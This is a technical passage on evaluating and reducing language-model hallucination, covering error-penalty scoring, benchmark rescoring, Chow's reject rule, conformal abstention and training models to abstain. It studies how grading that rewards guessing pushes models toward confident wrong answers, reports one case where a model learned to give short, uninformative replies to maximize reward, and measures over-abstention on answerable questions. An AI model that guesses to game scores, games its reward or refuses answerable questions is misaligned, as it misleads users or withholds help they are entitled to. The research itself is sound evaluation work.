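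An experiment that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 gives an idea of what repeated sampling costs. Four models each answered five versions of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, twice per version. The roughly 173,000 answers cost $2,778.56, or about 1.6 cents each including the judging. At that price, one pass through SimpleQA costs about $70 per model, and 100 draws per question cost about $7,000. Drawing 1,000 answers per question, as Jesson and colleagues did to estimate the posterior hallucination rate (PHR), would cost about $70,000, though small models with short answers are much cheaper.

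The mechanism cannot be observed, however large the budget, so a benchmark for the posterior definition has to use either data generated by a known rule or additional real examples of the task. Neither suits a question about someone's birthday.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Suppose there are m possible specific answers and at least one of them earns the point. The model's probabilities that each answer earns the point must add up to at least 1, so the answer most likely to earn it has an expected score of at least 1/m, while abstaining always scores 0.

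The size of the incentive to guess depends on the question. On average, guessing at 1,000 unknown birthdays gains fewer than three points, while guessing at 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options gains 250. The proof identifies the behaviour that earns the highest score, but whether training has produced that behaviour has to be tested empirically.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such grading is. Their list follows.

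| Benchmark | Grading method | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Equivalence to a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | Programs check whether the response follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Unit tests of a software patch | None |
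| WildBench | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour hallucination. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

Some tests outside this group do reward abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell, because the question has no answer. Choosing that option doesn't require a model to recognize a gap in its own knowledge.

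Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always stated 0 per cent confidence would have a perfect calibration error of 0 if its answers were all wrong, and the worst possible error, 100 per cent, if they were all right.

### Two models on SimpleQA

In OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare an older model, o4-mini, with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last three rows of the table show the models' results rescored per 100 questions, with L points deducted for each wrong answer and 0 points for abstaining.

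| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score at L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score at L = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at L = 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini wins only if errors cost almost nothing. The scores are equal at L = 2/49, or about 0.04, and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads at any higher penalty. Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat them.

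Lenient grading would add to the advantage of a model that guesses more. Suppose the grader accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers as right. At L = 0, o4-mini's score rises to about 28 and gpt-5-thinking-mini's to about 23, which more than doubles the gap. A penalty increases the effect because each wrongly accepted answer then raises the score by 1 + L points. At L = 3, the grader's mistakes add 15 points to o4-mini's score and only 5 to gpt-5-thinking-mini's. More draws would not correct this if the grader makes the same mistake every time.

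Such mistakes are a realistic concern because many benchmarks use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to math problems. Jackson and colleagues compared several candidate graders with human grading before choosing one. Their grader has a category for partly correct answers. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8, the grader counts "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

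### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should tell the model what the penalty is. They call a question "open rubric" if its text makes clear how errors and abstentions affect the score, and "closed rubric" otherwise. With L = 3, for instance, the question would explain that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and an abstention earns 0. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right exceeds the correctness threshold t = L/(1 + L), here 75 per cent. (The 2025 version of the paper pairs this threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

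A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention, giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. At t = 0.75, for example, an error becomes (0 − 0.75)/0.25 = −3.

Each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, because no single penalty suits every use. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often will win at some values and one that abstains often will win at others, and neither has any information about which behaviour the evaluator wants. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

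A rerun of the SimpleQA comparison shows that an instruction to guess can change which model scores higher. In the closed-rubric version, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6 per cent. When the question told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 per cent and o4-mini 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2 per cent of the questions to 1.5 per cent. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so roughly 9 per cent of the additional answers were right. Its original accuracy slightly understated how many questions it could answer correctly, but abstaining had mostly avoided wrong answers.

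### An experiment with a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

The check uses a little information about the conditional distribution to decide whether to release a single output. In the Australian example (Canberra 60 per cent, Sydney 30, Melbourne 10), two independent answers are both Canberra 36 per cent of the time, and they agree on a wrong city 10 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.1²). Compared with answering every time, the check therefore lowers the expected score from 0.60 to 0.36 at L = 0, but raises it from 0.20 to 0.26 at L = 1 and from −0.60 to 0.06 at L =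 3.

The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers ran the models in February 2026 with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. They asked each question with no rubric, then with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question without and with the check.

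| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share fell from 28 to 9 per cent, while right answers fell by 10 percentage points. For the other models, right answers fell by 3 to 13 points and wrong answers by 10 to 32. A developer who looked only at the first column would reject the check because they would not see the drop in wrong answers.

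With open rubrics, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they were answering too often even though the question stated the penalty for an error. With one exception, they did abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

The open rubric doesn't account for all of this. The second column shows that a penalty of 1 favoured the check even when the question didn't mention the penalty. The improvement at L = 0 comes from a different check, in which the model compared its two answers and returned the better one, because abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty. An open rubric makes this switch possible by indicating which check the program should use. It also lets a model adjust without any check. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the penalty.

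Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A good open-rubric score shows that a model can follow a stated threshold, but not that it will choose a sensible one when a patient asks about a dose. A closed benchmark with penalties suited to each question could test that, although assessing the different harms would be difficult. The scoring also does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

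### Scoring the whole distribution

All the scores so far grade answers that a model has actually given. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, instead grades the probabilities behind them. For a multiple-choice question with an added "I don't know" option, let p be the model's probability for the correct answer, w the total for all wrong answers and k the probability of "I don't know". In its default form, the Distributional Correctness Score is

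DCS = (p − w) × (1 − k).

The score ranges from −1, when the model is certain to give a wrong answer, to 1, when it is certain to give the right one. A model that is certain to say "I don't know" scores 0. An evaluator can weight p and w to set a different threshold for answering.

Burns compares two models on a question whose correct answer is C.

| | A | B | C | D | I don't know | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
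| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | −0.19 |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | 0.12 |

The score is (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 for model 1 and (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 for model 2. Greedy decoding gives C for both models, so both get full marks on an ordinary accuracy test. Their scores differ here because model 2 puts much of its remaining probability on abstaining rather than on wrong answers.

Since p, w and k add up to 1, the default formula simplifies to p² − w². Negative marking with a penalty of L = 1 gives an average score of p − w over many random draws, which is −0.19 for model 1 and 0.19 for model 2. It can also separate these two models, then, if the evaluator samples repeatedly instead of taking only the most probable answer. Computing DCS directly avoids repeated sampling, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed list of options.

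DCS also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a model has good reason to give A a 70 per cent chance of being right and B 30 per cent. If it reports those probabilities, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.16. If it puts all its probability on A, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. Burns intends this because the questions have fixed answers and the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities. But detection methods such as semantic entropy need a model's distribution to reflect its uncertainty, and training a model to maximize DCS could remove that evidence.

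Burns scored six open models on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68 per cent. Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign that the models have a significant tendency to hallucinate, but the scores partly reflect the number of answer options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and "I don't know" scores 0.2² − 0.6² = −0.32. With two options it scores 0, and with ten it scores −0.66. DialoGPT-Medium, the weakest model, came close to these values, with −0.34 on MMLU, −0.62 on the ten-option MMLU-Pro and 0.00 on the two-option PIQA. The results for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are stronger evidence of hallucination. Five of the six models scored between −0.39 and −0.45, worse than an even spread, so they had concentrated their probability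 on wrong answers.

DCS uses the whole distribution, but the answer key determines which options are wrong, so DCS does not measure hallucination under the posterior definition. For example, a model certain of a popular misconception has a DCS of −1 but a PHR near 0.

### What share of what?

A published hallucination rate can have any of several denominators. The SimpleQA figures show how much the choice matters.

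| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 99% | 33% |

OpenAI's announcement uses the first row. AA-Omniscience uses the last. If c, i, q and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partly correct and declined answers, Jackson and colleagues define

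hallucination rate = i / (i + q + a).

Their main score is 100 × (c − i)/(c + i + q + a), which sets the penalty at L = 1 and gives no credit for partly correct answers. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. It doesn't state the penalty, so a model can't infer that the threshold for answering is 50 per cent.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' 6,000-question test, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44, according to the test's page. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in November 2025, at 39 per cent each, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent. The highest accuracy rose to 57 per cent for GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis results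 from April 2026, and to 67 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the September page, 1 per cent. A model can achieve such a rate only by declining nearly every question it can't answer, or by giving partly correct answers.

A model's rate can also rise when it learns more answers. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50 per cent. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still makes 30 errors, but its rate rises to 30/40, or 75 per cent.

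Similarly, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, against 63.6 for its predecessor, Fable 5. However, wrong answers rose only from about 22 to 24 per cent of all questions. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4 to 67.2 per cent, and the two models had the same overall score.

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent.

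These figures are enough to work out roughly how many answers were right and wrong per 100 questions, and to rescore two of the leaders. The scores in the table use unrounded counts.

| | Right | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

The two models swap ranks at a penalty of about 0.5. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, and someone who can't should probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

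Other current tests handle errors differently. In the version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, judges compare legal documents with the source files, and a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Google factuality benchmark reports a separate "hedging rate" and relies on Wikipedia to check what models recall from memory.

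Hallucination now also affects a prominent general ranking, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues called for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Sebastian Raschka gives its weights as 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for the "non-hallucination rate", presumably 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate.

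This combination can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model matches Fable 5.1's September figures of about 672 right, 238 wrong and 90 declined or partly correct per 1,000 questions. If it correctly answers one question that it used to decline, its accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.010 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 238/328 to 238/327, which subtracts 0.011 points, so the index falls slightly. Using wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this. Benchmarks could also publish the counts of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply the penalty that fits their use.

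## When abstaining helps under each definition

When a benchmark penalizes errors, a model does better to abstain on some questions. If hallucination means giving a false answer, an old rule from pattern recognition determines which ones. Under the posterior definition, the same rule works only if the definition is changed, because "I don't know" can itself be an improbable response.

### Chow's rule

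Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a program that classifies patterns and may reject doubtful ones. The rule depends on the losses assigned to a correct prediction, an error and a rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) puts the loss for a rejection between those for a correct prediction and an error. If the loss for a rejection were greater than the loss for an error, the program should never reject.

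With the scoring from the previous section, where an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the correctness threshold t.

In the earlier two-mechanism example, mechanism 1 has a posterior probability of 0.7 and mechanism 2 has 0.3. Under the posterior definition, answer A is acceptable only if mechanism 1 is real, so p = 0.7. Answering A scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at L = 1 and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at L = 3, so the model should answer at L = 1 and abstain at L = 3. Answering and abstaining are equally good at L = 7/3.

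Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for an error, which corresponds to L = 4 and a threshold of 0.8. The decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A model can therefore follow the rule with poorly calibrated probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

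*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the common approach of putting estimated probabilities into the formula. This works badly when the estimates are overconfident. If a model gives its answers a 90 per cent chance of being right but only 60 per cent are, the predicted average score at L = 3 is 0.6, but the actual average is −0.6.

### Doubting one answer and doubting the whole distribution

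Chow's rule applies to a particular answer. A developer could instead abstain whenever the posterior hallucination rate (PHR), the chance that a sampled answer is a hallucination, exceeds 1 − t. The two policies differ even in the two-mechanism example, where the PHR is 0.423.

| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score for releasing A | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Expected score for releasing B | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
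| Policy based on the sampled answer | Release A, withhold B | Release A, withhold B | Withhold both |
| Policy based on the PHR | Release both | Withhold both | Withhold both |

At L = 1, the PHR policy releases B, which is a hallucination 70 per cent of the time. At L = 2, it withholds A, although releasing A would gain 0.1 points on average. If L is below 7/3, a model that can compare its answers would do better still by always naming A instead of sampling.

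The PHR policy can also abstain on a question that has a safe answer. Suppose the integrals in a prompt fit two mechanisms equally well. One always reduces its fractions and answers "18/1", while the other gives "18/1" or "54/3" with equal probability. A sampled answer is "54/3" a quarter of the time, and there is an even chance that this is a hallucination, so the PHR is 0.125. At L = 9, the policy abstains because this exceeds its threshold of 0.1, even though "18/1" is acceptable under both mechanisms.

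In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection, that semantic entropy measures the uncertainty of the whole output distribution and so doesn't seem directly suited to deciding whether to use a given response. A rate for the whole prompt is more useful before there is an answer to judge, for example when a program must decide whether to ask the user for more examples.

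Neither policy stops a model from repeating a misconception that nearly all its training data support, because the PHR is near 0 and the model's own estimate of p is near 1. Under the posterior definition, the repeated misconception is not a hallucination, so there is no reason to abstain.

### Is "I don't know" a hallucination?

In their theorem about arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that "I don't know" is a valid response, even to a prompt on which the source of the training data never abstains.

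The posterior definition has no such exemption. In the news example, a mechanism that uses only the four topic labels would practically never produce "I don't know", so that response is outside its likely set and counts as a hallucination. A model that always abstained would have a PHR of 1, worse than one that guessed. Even if the mechanism gave the correct answer 99 per cent of the time and "I don't know" 1 per cent, the abstention would still be outside the likely set at ε = 0.05.

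Some mechanisms abstain regularly. For example, an annotator might write "unclear" beside snippets that fit no topic, which makes "unclear" an ordinary label that can be right or wrong. A model might instead output "unclear" because it is uncertain which labelling scheme the annotator followed. If it does this for an obvious sports story, the posterior definition correctly counts the label as a hallucination, even though the model was abstaining.

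The solution is to treat abstention as an action outside the set of responses, as Chow's framework already does. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* presents a two-class version in which the probabilities cover only the two classes, and rejection is a third output that is never an input's true class.

For the posterior definition, let q(y | x) be the probability that the system releases response y, and a the probability that it abstains, so that all these probabilities add up to 1. The likely sets stay as they were, because they describe the mechanism and not the system. The chance of releasing a hallucination is then

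Σ_f p(f | D) × Σ_{y ∉ S(f, x)} q(y | x),

where y ranges over ordinary responses only. Dividing by 1 − a gives the rate among released answers. If the system in the two-mechanism example samples an answer and releases only A, it answers 69 per cent of the time. It releases a hallucination 21 per cent of the time, which is 30 per cent of its answers. If it always abstains, the first rate is 0 and the second is undefined, so an evaluator has to report how often the system answers as well.

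### What it costs to avoid hallucination

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. Under an output-level definition they are right, since a program that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement about the world. Under the posterior definition, the argument works only if abstention is a separate action.

They add that avoiding hallucination doesn't necessarily take a large model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to estimate its confidence on each question.

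Abstaining makes a model less calibrated to its training text, because the model outputs "I don't know" more often than the text does. The lower bounds for calibrated models imply that any model that avoids errors about unseen facts must be miscalibrated in this way.

This miscalibration matters less to users than the term suggests. The model has become worse at predicting what the source would write, but it can still be perfectly calibrated about whether its own answers are right.

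Abstaining also reduces coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. Real models withhold some right answers and release some wrong ones because they can't detect their errors perfectly.

Kalai and colleagues propose a goal they call behavioral calibration. For any stated threshold t, the model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. An auditor can check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking it for probabilities. When t is 0.9, for instance, at least 90 per cent of the answers it gives should be right.

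### Conformal abstention

Chow's rule needs a reliable probability for each answer. Conformal methods need only a score that tends to be higher for right answers, because they set the threshold using questions with known answers. In the simplest version that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe, the procedure is:

1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding, then ten more times at temperature 0.9. The score is the number of further answers that the model judges to match the first.
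2. The developer repeats this for n calibration questions and marks the first answers that are wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the wrong answers k that the system would release. The chosen threshold is the lowest one for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the error rate that the developer will accept.
4. The system answers a new question if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains.

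The probability of answering the next question wrongly is then at most α. This holds for any model and any score, provided the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same pool in no particular order. The new question is then no more likely to cause an error than the others, and the added 1 covers the case where it does. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold can let through up to nine errors. With only eight, even zero errors would not satisfy the condition, so the system would have to decline every question.

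The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a version that holds with high probability. For 1,000 independent calibration questions and α = 0.1, the error rate is at most about 13.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

They tested the method with Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on puzzles about when a person could have visited a certain place. With 3,200 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the system that counted matching answers declined 11 per cent of the questions and answered 6.5 per cent wrongly. A system that used the answer's log probability declined 22 per cent and answered 8.4 per cent wrongly. Log probability depends heavily on length, and many of the answers were long. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

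The error rates are shares of all questions, including those the system declined. In the log-probability test, about 11 per cent of the released answers were wrong, although the system met its 10 per cent target. A system that answered only a fifth of all questions could get half its answers wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. For the puzzles, a language model decided whether a long answer matched the reference. After checking 100 cases by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. A 10 per cent limit on measured errors could therefore allow a true error rate as high as 15 per cent.

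When a question has several good answers, the test for whether two responses match should allow for that. The theory lets any two equally correct responses match, so "London" and "Paris" can match when the request is for a European capital. But the prompts in the experiments asked the model how similar two answers were or whether they meant the same thing. A system using those prompts might decline to name a capital because its sampled answers differed.

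### A guarantee about the answers given

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users need to know how likely an answer is to be right, given that the system chose to answer. Their method first fixes the share of questions the system should answer. For a share of 60 per cent, it sets the threshold for abstaining at the uncertainty score that about 60 per cent of the calibration questions fall below.

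They then use Bayes' rule to find a lower limit for accuracy. Let c be the number of calibration questions that the model answers correctly, 1 − β roughly the share of those correct answers that the threshold keeps, and 1 − α the intended share of questions answered. The limit is

P(right | answered) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose the model answers 500 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and a threshold releases 60 per cent of all its answers and 90 per cent of the correct ones. The formula then gives 0.9/0.601 × 0.5, or about 0.75.

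Xu and colleagues present this as a finite-sample guarantee under exchangeability, but the guarantee is weaker for the last factor. Exchangeability makes the model's true accuracy equal to c/n on average over calibration sets, not for the developer's particular set. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 50 per cent accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 47 per cent, the limit drops to about 0.70. A developer should therefore add a safety margin, especially with a small calibration set.

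The "geometry" in the title refers to the uncertainty score. As a model processes a question, each layer updates a list of numbers that represents each token. Xu and colleagues measure how much the parts of the network thought to store facts contribute to these updates, and how far they change the representation's direction. A large contribution suggests that the model is using something it has learned. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0 per cent of the released answers were right, more than with any competing score.

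Both methods control errors that an evaluator can mark. A similar guarantee for the posterior definition would need calibration prompts whose mechanisms the developer knows.

### Training models to abstain

A developer can also change the model itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. For each response, a program retrieved web documents and a second model checked the response against them. The reward was 1 if the second model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, so "I don't know" earned as much as a correct answer.

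With this reward alone, a model could get the maximum reward by always abstaining, as if L were infinite. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour discouraged this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low in one test, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses.

The next table gives results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, the difficult science questions mentioned earlier. Some percentages are calculated from the reported error rates and accuracies.

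| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. Its accuracy stayed almost the same when the researchers required an answer to every question, so it hadn't lost knowledge of the facts. But the trained model still scores −9 points per 100 questions on PopQA at L = 1, compared with 16 on GPQA, so it should have abstained even more often on PopQA.

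Training also affected longer texts, reducing the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. In effect, the model abstained on individual claims by leaving them out.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training the model itself against training a separate selector that decides whether to release the model's answers. They used Qwen3-14B and scored a right answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, which gives the same incentives as a penalty of L.

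The selector was a copy of the same model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, given only the question and the answer. The researchers then calibrated its predictions on 500 other questions. A simpler filter used the original model's estimate that its answer was true, calibrated in the same way. The results below are averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Both test sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, contain short factual questions, but all training and calibration used TriviaQA.

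| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
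| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The original model still answered too often when told the threshold. On NQ-Open, every method scored below a program that always abstained, partly because automatic grading sometimes rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. After a partial human review, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering helped or hurt. Changing datasets also breaks the exchangeability that conformal guarantees require, so a threshold set on one kind of question may not be safe for another.

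The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unsuitable. Results varied widely between training runs, and none of the changes to the training method had a clear effect. Terven and colleagues also identify an obstacle in the method, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, so these reward comparisons give it no incentive to abstain. The model has to abstain at least occasionally before it can learn when to abstain.

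### Confident falsehoods

High-certainty errors limit any method that abstains according to the model's own uncertainty. The conformal guarantee still holds when they occur, but the system may be able to answer few questions or none. Suppose that on 12 per cent of the calibration questions the model gives a wrong answer and all ten further samples match it. With α = 0.1, any threshold that allows some answers also allows all of these errors, which exceed the limit, so the system must decline every question.

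Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks an answer if the average of three signals, each between 0 and 1, is below 0.45. The signals are agreement among three answers, agreement after rephrasing the question, and the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. Ten of the 50 test questions came with two sources that contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, should have abstained on these, but the gate let through seven of the ten answers from each.

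The models had picked one source and consistently repeated its answer. The three signals on these questions were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26. Even at these minimums, their average is 0.463, which gives 1 − 0.463, or about 0.54, just under the limit. An explicit instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors.

Hintsanen counts any answer to a question with conflicting sources as a hallucination, even if the model followed the accurate source. An output-level definition based on truth would count only the false answers. If the context makes both sources equally plausible, the ideal PHR is 0.5, as in the Freedonia example, but a model that always follows the same source would probably have an estimated PHR close to 0.

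### Refusing questions the model could answer

The instruction that prevented those errors also made both models refuse to answer one of the ten questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Hintsanen reports this as 10 per cent over-abstention, but a single question is too little evidence to estimate a rate.

A second test shows how evaluators can overlook the problem. Hintsanen asked the models 100 TruthfulQA questions without any supporting text and counted every abstention as correct. The gate blocked 98 to 100 of each model's answers. That is a good result if a system may use only supplied evidence. But a user who wanted true answers from the model's memory would have received almost none, even to questions the model could answer.

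In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on TriviaQA and withheld the 25 per cent of answers with the highest semantic entropy. Accuracy rose from 84.4 per cent on all answers to 92.6 per cent on those that remained. Per 100 questions, this removed about 10 wrong answers but also about 15 right ones.

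| Per 100 questions | All answers released | 25 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 84.4 | 69.5 |
| Wrong | 15.6 | 5.6 |
| Score at L = 1 | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Score at L = 3 | 37.6 | 52.8 |

Abstaining on these questions helps only if L is above about 1.5. The higher accuracy among the remaining answers doesn't show whether abstaining helps, because it leaves out the right answers that the system withheld.

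Chow's rule withholds some right answers. At a threshold of 0.75, it withholds nearly three right answers for each wrong one among answers just below the threshold. This is worthwhile because the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one.

Abstaining withholds many right answers when the uncertainty score is poor at separating them from wrong ones. In the experiment by Terven and colleagues, at least 45 per cent of the original model's answers on TriviaQA were right. Yet at a threshold of 0.85, the simple filter released only two of 2,000 answers, because almost none had an estimated probability that high. The selector released 20.9 per cent of answers, and 11.3 per cent of those were wrong. It increased coverage by providing better information about each answer, whereas lowering the threshold would have done so only by accepting more errors.

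A model may have reason to abstain because of a problem with the question, not only because its confidence is low. Terven and colleagues mention AbstentionBench, a test that includes questions with missing information or false premises. The best response to such a question may be to ask for the missing detail or correct the premise. Comparing p with t isn't enough to decide between these responses and "I don't know".

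### Stating doubt in words

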